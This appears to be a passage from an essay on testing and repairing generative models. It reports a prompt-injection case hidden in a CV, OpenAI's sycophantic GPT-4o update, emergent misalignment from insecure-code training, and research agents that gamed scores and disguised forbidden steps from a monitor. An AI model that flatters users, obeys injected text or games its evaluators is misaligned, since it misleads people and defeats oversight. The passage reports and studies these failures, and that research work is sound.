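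In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University in London, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, yet also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Modest reliability is enough for many uses of a chatbot, but not for an agent that can do irreversible damage in a single task.

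### Evidence other than tests

Engineers of conventional software get around the limit partly by reading the code, as they could with CrowdStrike's bounds check. Reading the code also lets testers divide the inputs into groups. If a program handles every payment smaller than the balance the same way, one test can represent millions of payments.

Engineers can also isolate a system's most dangerous function in a small part with few connections to the rest. They could check the circuit that cut off the Therac-25's beam after one excessive pulse, for example, without understanding the rest of the machine. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that life-critical systems need rigorous mathematical proof, and that proof will be practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

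A proof can cover cases that no tester will ever try. Wolfram demonstrates this in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* with Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a small table of rules. One of his machines appears to add 1 to any number. It gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 62, but for 63 it gives 72. A tester who stopped at 62 would have seen 63 correct results.

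Wolfram can prove that a machine that really does add 1 will always do so. To add 1 to a binary number, the machine has to change the last 0 to a 1 and every 1 after it to a 0, so that 0111 (seven) becomes 1000 (eight). The proof covers every possible number in two steps. It shows that the machine makes the right changes when no 1s follow the last 0, and that if it does so for a run of 1s of any given length, it also does so for a run one digit longer.

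Wolfram also explains that programmers can't prove everything because proofs can become arbitrarily long as programs get more complicated, and searching for a proof can take as much work as running the program. Even experts who favour proof can't show by experiment that it makes software more reliable at the level aircraft need. Butler and Finelli concede that the choice between proof and running several versions that vote on the output must rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

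Developers of generative models have some of these methods. They can partition a system by putting ordinary software around the model, and they can prove things about that software. They can't yet read the weights the way a programmer reads code, so they have no reliable way to sort inputs into groups that the model will treat alike. Proofs about the model itself are hard because of its size and because they need an exact statement of what is to be proved. "Adds 1 to any number" is such a statement, but nobody has written one for what it means never to flatter a user in any conversation.

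### Two kinds of injection

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, a flaw that security engineers can remove completely, but it may be permanent in generative models.

When a visitor searches an online shop, the website uses the visitor's words in a database command, usually written in a language called SQL. If the programmer pastes the words directly into the command, a malicious visitor can type something that the database will treat as a further command, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database. This attack is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's words separately. The database then never treats the words as a command, so nobody needs to test everything a visitor might type.

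Prompt injection is the corresponding attack on a language model. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve her for an interview, which it may then do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that many security specialists wrongly assume the two attacks are alike. A database treats commands differently from data, whereas a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of it. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection.

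Developers can make the attack less likely to succeed by marking the CV as data, training the model to give priority to the recruiter's instructions, or using software to look for suspicious text. Looking for known phrases works badly because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction. None of these methods rules the attack out. The 3/n rule assumes that inputs are drawn at random, so an attacker has an advantage because he can choose his. Even if an attack works only once in 5,000 attempts, he may be willing to make that many.

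David C therefore recommends assuming that outsiders can always confuse the model, and using conventional software to limit what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would give a stranger. The rule works, but it prevents some of the things people most want from an assistant, such as reading an invoice and paying it. Where the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

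His forecast applies to current models, and somebody may design one that keeps instructions and data apart. But even a complete remedy may take years to spread. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. Better default settings have since made them rare. People who regard generative models as broken products could fairly take this history as support for their view, because it shows that companies can be slow to protect the public even when they know how.

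### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI carried out one of the quickest repairs of a widely used model. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April that made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's written instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

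OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a score that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

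An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The change in weighting is enough to reverse the result, even though nobody asked for flattery and both signals are reasonable things to measure.

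OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the company's pre-release checks tested for it. The tests it did run gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

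Much of this is familiar from conventional software. Willison (2025) likened OpenAI's account to a good report on a computer outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, which is the usual follow-up. Raji and colleagues would find the failure familiar, since the product was released without an obvious test.

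OpenAI repaired the model by restoring the previous version. A model's weights are a file, so putting back the old file restores the old behaviour exactly, even in conversations nobody has tested. Retraining cannot give as strong a guarantee. But a rollback works only if an acceptable earlier version exists, and it removes the update's improvements along with the fault. OpenAI could not take out the sycophancy and keep the rest of the update, as a programmer might after finding a faulty line of code. Its explanation of the cause was also an "early assessment", much less certain than the Ariane board's reconstruction of how the rocket was lost.

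### Narrow training with broad effects

Several changes to GPT-4o's training had combined to produce behaviour that none of them seemed to produce alone. A single, very narrow change can have a stranger effect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each pairing a user's request for code with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

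The retrained model wrote insecure code on new tasks more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. One answer suggested hiring a hitman after a user complained about a husband, and another said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight such questions, 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The group first reported this effect, which it calls emergent misalignment, in February 2025.

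Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they trained the model on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps to teach a class about security. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. They suspect that the model learns from the intention the examples seem to express, which in the original set looks like a wish to secretly harm the user.

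The effect does not depend on code. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and found misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues also produced it with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and it often added numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then trained another model on the sequences without the instruction to be evil. That model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

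Betley and colleagues tested whether stopping the training early would prevent the misalignment. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, and examined it every ten training steps. The models trained on insecure code began to differ clearly from the others in their misaligned answers after about 40 steps, but their coding skill had started to diverge earlier and kept improving afterwards. Stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment would therefore also have stopped the model from fully learning the task.

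These experiments matter for repair because developers also correct models by training them on a limited set of examples. A programmer who changes one function can look up which other parts of the program use it, but there was no similar way to look up how 6,000 coding examples would affect a model's advice about marriage. The result surprised even specialists. The experiments weren't themselves attempts at repair, since the researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, and most of the training examples were artificial. Betley and colleagues also warn that answers to their questions may not predict whether a model would do harm in practice.

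### Repairs that pass the tests

Emergent misalignment is also useful for studying repair, because researchers know what caused it and can try to undo it. Mixing harmless examples into the training data seemed to work well. According to earlier research cited by Betley and colleagues, at least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before the model became broadly misaligned. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples also noticeably reduced the problem.

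The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez questioned repairs of this kind in September 2026, in the Science Media Centre's roundup on the model that OpenAI had held back. He said that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily deal with the underlying issue, and he wanted evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues had already looked for such evidence in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry,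 4.3% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none when they left out the maritime industry.

The researchers found the same pattern with insecure code. When 90% of the training examples contained insecure code and 10% were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked it to answer in a Python template, which looked like the coding examples, the rate rose to 25%. Even with only 5% insecure code in the mixture, the template could bring out some misalignment. The earlier threshold of 75% therefore described what the standard questions could detect.

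Training on harmless conversations afterwards had the same weakness. After 10,000 such examples, models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when the question contained a hint of code. Dubiński and colleagues tried a third repair, inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the harmful examples that makes the behaviour acceptable, for instance that cheating is allowed in this exercise. This is meant to stop the model from learning to behave badly in general. Models trained this way passed the standard tests, but statements of a similar form could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning.

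Random testing would have trouble finding a failure like the one about fishing. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 mentions fishing and that 8.7% of those go wrong. The overall failure rate is then 87 in a million, or 870 failures a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. A tester who samples 10,000 conversations at random has about a 42% chance of seeing no failures. A tester who uses a fixed list of questions that don't mention fishing will never see the failure, however often he repeats them.

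Dubiński and colleagues could find these failures because they knew what was in the training data and could guess what to look for. The developer of a large commercial model would have trillions of words to consider. The researchers describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they don't dismiss the repairs, which often removed misalignment where there was no hint and made it less common where there was one. Training on the model's own answers, or on examples that include reasoning, reduced the hidden misalignment further but didn't remove it. Still, their results justify Barez's doubt, because a developer could honestly report 0% misalignment on every standard test and have a model that behaves badly in particular circumstances.

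### Repairs that hold on new tests

A more hopeful result came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair small, publicly available models. They chose ten failures for the agents to work on, including sycophancy, deception, prompt injection and invented facts.

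Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing a method, and trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five sets of test questions. The agents could read each other's results before trying again, and they continued for up to 48 hours. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test questions for training, and the scoring program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

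The score for each test measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result a method had closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80%, for example, would close half the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which for three tests is the cube root of their product, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third would score zero overall. This was meant to stop agents from doing well on one test at the expense of the others.

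For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also kept a set of test questions hidden from the agents. Models repaired with the agents' top method did better than the original model on all ten sets. The researchers then applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains carried over. They also used Petri, a program that holds open-ended conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour, and the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

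This is the sort of evidence Barez asked for, and one further experiment supports him more directly. When the agents could improve a model on only one set of test questions, the repair did not carry over to other tests. Training against several different benchmarks therefore has a better chance of changing the underlying behaviour than training against a single one, which may only teach the model to pass that benchmark.

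The repairs reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the complete set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap. The new tests also don't answer the objection about fishing, because a hidden benchmark for deception still contains only questions that somebody thought of. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks, which commercial models usually get. They also point out that agents can't work on a failure that nobody has a test for. OpenAI lacked such a test for sycophancy in April 2025, although the problem was well known.

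The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' proposals on all seven failures for which there were any. But the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' reported score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison.

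The researchers also tried the approach on one commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. That is impressive for so little data, but the tests covered only the ten chosen failures, and two of the study's three authors worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme.

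A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most often, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts, but the researchers acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

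*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even if AI agents never cheat, their research may look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers could then become confident in a repair that hasn't worked. Partly to reduce this danger, Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests can measure. Their results are weaker evidence about problems where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

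### Changing a model from the inside

Barez also said that researchers should investigate the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, which is closer to how an engineer traces a failure to a fault. Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, has begun to make this possible for a few kinds of behaviour.

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations for many misaligned answers and many acceptable ones, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations. To test whether this direction affects what the model does, they can scale it to a vector v of length 1 and replace the model's current activations, h, with h − (h·v)v. This removes the part of h that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. For example,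 if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Betley and colleagues review several studies that applied similar methods to emergent misalignment. One found a "misalignment direction" that researchers could remove to suppress the behaviour. Another changed the amount of misalignment by adding or subtracting "persona vectors", directions associated with character traits, either during training or when the model was answering. A third broke the activations down into features and found one associated with a toxic persona. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code.

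The last finding suggests why coding examples affected advice about marriage, and it gives developers something specific to change. It also weakens the claim that no one can locate the causes of steering failures, and makes Amodei's expectation that researchers will learn to diagnose models from their internals seem more reasonable. However, a direction that influences a behaviour may not be its only cause.

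There is less evidence that such repairs hold outside the tests used to develop them. Betley and colleagues report that suppressing the relevant activations during training can substantially reduce misalignment, but this leaves open how much misalignment remains and where it appears. The three repairs that Dubiński and colleagues found inadequate did not include this one. A useful next experiment would be to remove the misalignment direction from the model trained on poisonous recipes and then ask it about fishing trips.

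Chen's agents provide some indirect evidence. Their methods were meant to make models resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. The methods combined further training with a change to an internal direction that controls whether a model refuses. The top method beat the original model on the hidden test, but much of the improvement may have come from the further training, so the result doesn't show how well the internal change works by itself.

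An internal repair would be most valuable if it could replace some of the testing. If researchers could show that a model cannot produce a certain behaviour without a particular feature, then removing that feature would work like a bounds check and cover conversations that nobody has tried. They can't show this for emergent misalignment, whose cause Betley and colleagues still call an open question. For now, researchers test internal repairs by asking the model questions and counting the bad answers, so the 3/n rule applies to these results too.

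## Whether steering failures become rarer as models grow more capable

Researchers measure a model's capability indirectly, usually by the number of weights in the model, the length of the reasoning it writes before answering, or its score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). These measures often rise together, but they don't have to. Better training can raise a model's benchmark score without adding weights, and the same model may write ten lines of reasoning about one question and ten pages about another. Failures might therefore become less frequent as models get larger, but stranger as models reason for longer.

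Whether failures become rarer also depends on which tasks people give the models. Suppose an old model fails on 10% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, while its successor fails on 2% and 15%. If people gave the old model only short tasks but give the new one long tasks four times out of five, the failure rate they experience rises from 10% to 12.4%. Researchers who test both models on the same tasks may therefore report that failures are getting rarer while users see more of them.

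### Larger models that did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with results published in 2023, offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning tasks asked the model to finish a famous saying with an unusual word. Given "Absence makes the heart grow" and told to end with "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder". They had learned the saying better, which made the usual ending more probable, and the instruction didn't raise the probability of "heavy" enough to offset this.

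This steering failure comes from the model having learned more. However, several of the trends reversed when researchers tested even larger models. The contest strongly supports the claim that increasing a model's size can make a particular failure more common for a while, but it is weak evidence about the long run.

### Treating a conversation as a control process

Researchers need a measurable definition of control to test whether larger models are easier to steer. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes one from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots.

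They describe a conversation as a process that moves from one state to the next. The starting state, x₀, is the text that opens the conversation. At each turn t the user supplies an input, uₜ, such as a request or a correction. The model, φ, turns everything so far into its next answer:

xₜ₊₁ = φ(xₜ, …, x₀; uₜ, …, u₀)

A readout, h, then measures the property the user cares about, yₜ = h(xₜ). Here yₜ could be the number of characters in an answer or a formality score from a separate program.

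The reachable set contains every value of y that some sequence of inputs can produce by turn t from a given starting state. The controllable set contains only the values that are reachable from every starting state. Suppose a conversation can open with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing, and the user then wants a five-word sentence. If some request produces one after every opening except "Hey", a length of five words is in three of the reachable sets but not in the controllable set.

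Because a single starting state can exclude a value, Cheng and colleagues also use a looser definition, in which a value belongs to the α-controllable set if it is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting states. With α at 0.25, five words would qualify.

A person can control a system in this sense and still not get what they ask for. If a lift's buttons are wired to the wrong floors, passengers can still reach every floor as long as some button leads to each one. Cheng and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately by comparing what the user requested with what the model produced.

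### How many conversations are enough

Nobody can work out a reachable set by reading a model's weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by holding many conversations with randomly chosen requests. They divide the possible results into N bins and count a bin as reachable from a given opening if the share of conversations that end in it is at least a set threshold, p.

If a bin has a probability of exactly p, the chance that m conversations all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one that should count is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk, δ_R, they need

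m ≥ ln(δ_R/N) / ln(1 − p)

conversations from each opening, and never fewer than N.

They also have to choose the number of openings, k. They keep only the bins that turn up for all k openings. A bin that falls short of the required share 1 − α will survive this by luck with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. They want the wrongly kept bins to amount to less than a small tolerance, ε, with a risk of at most δ_C that they don't. A standard inequality then gives

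k ≥ ln(ε × δ_C) / ln(1 − α)

The overall confidence is at least (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

Suppose a researcher scores formality from 0 to 1, divides the scale into ten bins, and sets p at 0.05. Cheng and colleagues set α at 0.1 and ε at 0.05. The researcher uses 57 openings and holds 182 conversations from each, or 10,374 in all. The chance that 182 conversations all miss a bin with a probability of 5% is 0.95¹⁸², or about 0.00009. Across ten bins, the risk of such a miss is at most ten times that, about 0.0009. For a single opening, 104 conversations would be enough for 95% confidence. The researcher needs 182 per opening because the risk recurs with each of the 57 openings, which brings the chance of avoiding a miss every time down to about 95%.

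The number of openings adds a separate risk of about 5%. The chance that an undeserving bin survives 57 openings is below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025, which is then divided by the tolerance of 0.05. Multiplying the two confidences, 0.95 × 0.95, gives an overall confidence of about 90%. To reach 95%, the researcher would need roughly 61 openings and 203 conversations from each.

These numbers are conservative because the bounds hold without any assumptions about how the model works. Cheng and colleagues tested the first bound on Gemma 3, a small language model from Google, by repeating the procedure 200 times. The formula required 104 conversations, which gave the intended confidence, but about 40 would have been enough.

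### What people could and could not control

For the formality test, Cheng and colleagues used three language models with 3 or 4 billion weights each: SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They asked each model for a story at a given level of formality. If the story missed the target, they told the model its score and whether it was too formal or too informal, then let the model try again, for up to five turns.

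Without examples, none of the three models could cover the whole range within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 could cover the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3 could not. Qwen3 followed the requests most closely, with a typical error of 0.09.

Feedback had a limited effect. In one conversation, the researchers asked Qwen3 for a text that was 96.31% formal. Its first attempt scored 99.72%, and the next three scored above 99.6%. Its last answer repeated, word for word, a sentence the researchers had already rejected as too formal.

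Success on one task also did not reliably predict success on another. Gemma 3 did well on formality, but people could not fully control whether it produced an odd or an even number. When the researchers asked for sentences with a particular average word length, the controllable part of the range was 61% for Gemma 3, 18% for SmolLM3 and 7% for Qwen3, which had been the best at formality. Qwen3 often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

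Image models had trouble with simple requests too. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, generally drew more objects when asked for more, but its typical error was about 3.5 objects. When asked to put an object in one of the corners or the centre, the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s could place objects in all five positions, but it did not reliably put the object in the requested one. Two models could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had little relation to the level requested, with a correlation below 0.1.

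Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, tested without being given examples, the share of the formality range that people could control kept growing up to the largest model. Accuracy improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-weight model's average error was still about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The largest Qwen3 model's average error of 0.25 is large. If the requested and actual formality were unrelated random numbers, they would differ by 0.33 on average. A model that ignored every request and always wrote with a formality of 0.5 would also have an average error of 0.25, though the Qwen3 model's answers did vary with the requests.

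The failures may be partly due to unclear requests, since few people could say what a story that is 37% formal looks like. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did much better with five examples and several rounds of feedback than the 14-billion-parameter model did without examples, so for this task a clearer request seems to have helped more than a larger model.

Larger models were also easier to control for string length and average word length, so the benefit isn't limited to formality. But all these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the guarantees apply only to the openings, requests and scoring program that the researchers chose.

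### Failures below the threshold

This method could easily miss a rare and serious failure. With p at 0.05, it discards any output that occurs in fewer than 5% of conversations from a given opening. That threshold is sensible for testing whether a chatbot can write informally, because an output that rarely appears is of little use.

Suppose a model gives lethal medical advice in one conversation in 1,000. A batch of 182 conversations has a 17% chance of containing at least one case. The advice enters the controllable set only if it appears in the batches from all 57 openings, so the researcher could finish all 10,374 conversations, see about ten cases of lethal advice, and report a controllable set that contains none.

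Lowering the threshold requires many more conversations. With p at 0.001 and the other risks unchanged, the researcher needs about 9,300 conversations from each opening, or more than half a million in total. For a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, the total is about 530 million. Testers face the same obstacle when they try to show that a failure is gone.

Controllability measures whether people can get the outputs they want, but safety depends most on whether they can prevent the outputs that nobody should get. By Cheng's definition, a model that can produce text at every level of toxicity is fully controllable for toxicity. The reachable set is more useful for safety because an operator could check whether the dangerous values lie outside it. But the check covers only randomly chosen requests and outputs more common than p, and an attacker chooses requests carefully. Cheng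 and colleagues mention hostile inputs as a possible future use of their method.

The Qwen3 results are therefore decent evidence that ordinary requests work better in larger models. They say almost nothing about rare failures.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

When failures become rarer, the remaining ones may also differ in kind. A model might make the same mistake every time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different mistake each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind dominates as models improve and tasks get harder.

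They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

To see how this measure behaves, suppose someone repeatedly asks two models how many days a parcel will take. The right answer is 10, and each model gives each of its two answers half the time.

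| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 13 or 17 | 15 | 25 | 4 | 29 | 14% |
| New model | 10 or 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The new model's average answer is closer to the truth, its answers vary less, and its error has fallen by more than 90%. But its incoherence has risen from 14% to 50%, because the bias fell faster than the variance.

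Hägele and colleagues applied the idea to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering hard science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how the model would behave in safety-relevant situations. In most experiments they collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula based on log probabilities, and for software they looked at which tests the repaired program passed.

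The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or, on software tasks, took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although they were about as accurate.

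Deliberately giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved performance and, in every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced incoherence. So the link between long attempts and incoherence doesn't show that reasoning itself makes answers vary more. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model has already made a mistake. Hägele and colleagues also cite several studies in which longer reasoning made performance worse, a newer form of inverse scaling.

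In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, a trend the researchers call noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as these models grew, just as it did between the two parcel models.

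When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, variance fell roughly in proportion to 1/E, while bias stayed the same. Averaging four answers from the new parcel model would cut its variance from 1 to 0.25 and leave its squared bias at 1. But an agent can't send four versions of an email and average them. The researchers point out that actions are often irreversible, and that random errors tend to build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them.

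They therefore forecast that advanced AI will sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. If they are right, Leveson's reactor is a better model of most future failures than Carlsmith's planning system, which resists correction because its plans are more likely to succeed if it does.

### Whether larger models are really less coherent

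*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay published in February 2026, soon after *The Hot Mess of AI*, accepts that incoherence may rise with task length but disputes the paper's claim about model size. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell as models grew in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. According to the essay, the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

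The essay also objects to the word "incoherence". A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias counts as highly incoherent although it rarely goes wrong, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. Low bias on exam questions therefore doesn't show that a highly capable system will have no harmful goals. A co-author of the paper replied that they agreed with some of the criticism, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment.

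Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule, and almost none of the possible dynamical systems steadily pursue a fixed goal. The essay's answer, which its author had Claude write, is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either. Developers train systems to be useful rather than picking them at random, and companies put great effort into training agents that can stick to a long task.

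Two shorter critiques challenge the conclusions on other grounds. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain some of the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about long reasoning but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three problems with different causes and remedies.

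The most damaging criticism of the results on size came in October 2026, when Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues re-examined the original data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They found that if a model's most common answer to a multiple-choice question is right, the formula counts practically all its errors as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores only 0.125.

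Over a set of questions, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose a small and a large model each answer ten questions ten times. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right eight times out of ten on each of the others. It gives 60 wrong answers, 10 of which differ from its usual answer, so its incoherence is about 17%. The large model is always right on five questions and right nine times out of ten on each of the others. It gives 5 wrong answers, all of which differ from its usual answer, so its incoherence is 100%. The large model scores as far more incoherent even though it departs from its usual answer half as often.

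Graham and colleagues then applied four simpler measures to the same data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They also fell on the science questions, so the larger models were more consistent in the ordinary sense of the word.

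The finding about reasoning length mostly holds up under this analysis. The formula gives high incoherence scores to models that are usually right, so it should make models look less incoherent on hard questions, but Hägele and colleagues found that they looked more incoherent. The software tasks also used a different formula. I don't expect the result to disappear, but the scores do not directly measure danger.

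### Contradictions in current models

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models themselves, using 175 questions to which a sensible system should give consistent answers. For example, they asked whether someone can drive home after four beers, and what the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. They asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups, so that no single speaker could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

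They measured the spread of the answers with entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all 20 answers agree, about 1.2 if one disagrees, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions.

The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranged from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. The least consistent model gave the same position in all 20 answers to 71% of the questions, and the most consistent did so for 94%. A second, much smaller judge gave similar results.

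This result is encouraging, but it covers only one narrow kind of steering failure. A model that always gave the same harmful answer would get a perfect score, and twenty attempts can miss rare contradictions. Graham and colleagues add that their idea of a clear-cut question may match what these companies train their models to say, which would favour the ordinary models.

Models with narrow extra training did much worse. One trained on the insecure code from Betley's experiments averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible kinds of answer. Another model was trained on individually harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography. It was as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

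Although Graham and colleagues dispute the measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*, these models match its description rather well, because they are both misaligned and inconsistent. We may learn little from them about a capable model with a stable bad goal. Some had also become less capable. The model trained on insecure code lost 16 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, and another, trained to exploit the way its work was scored, lost 20. Others contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability, so damage to general skills can't fully explain the inconsistency.

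Other studies that Graham and colleagues review give more mixed evidence about capable models. One had models choose between thousands of pairs of options and found that larger models' choices fitted a stable set of preferences more closely. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, but a later study, from 2026, found that models at every level of capability often did not.

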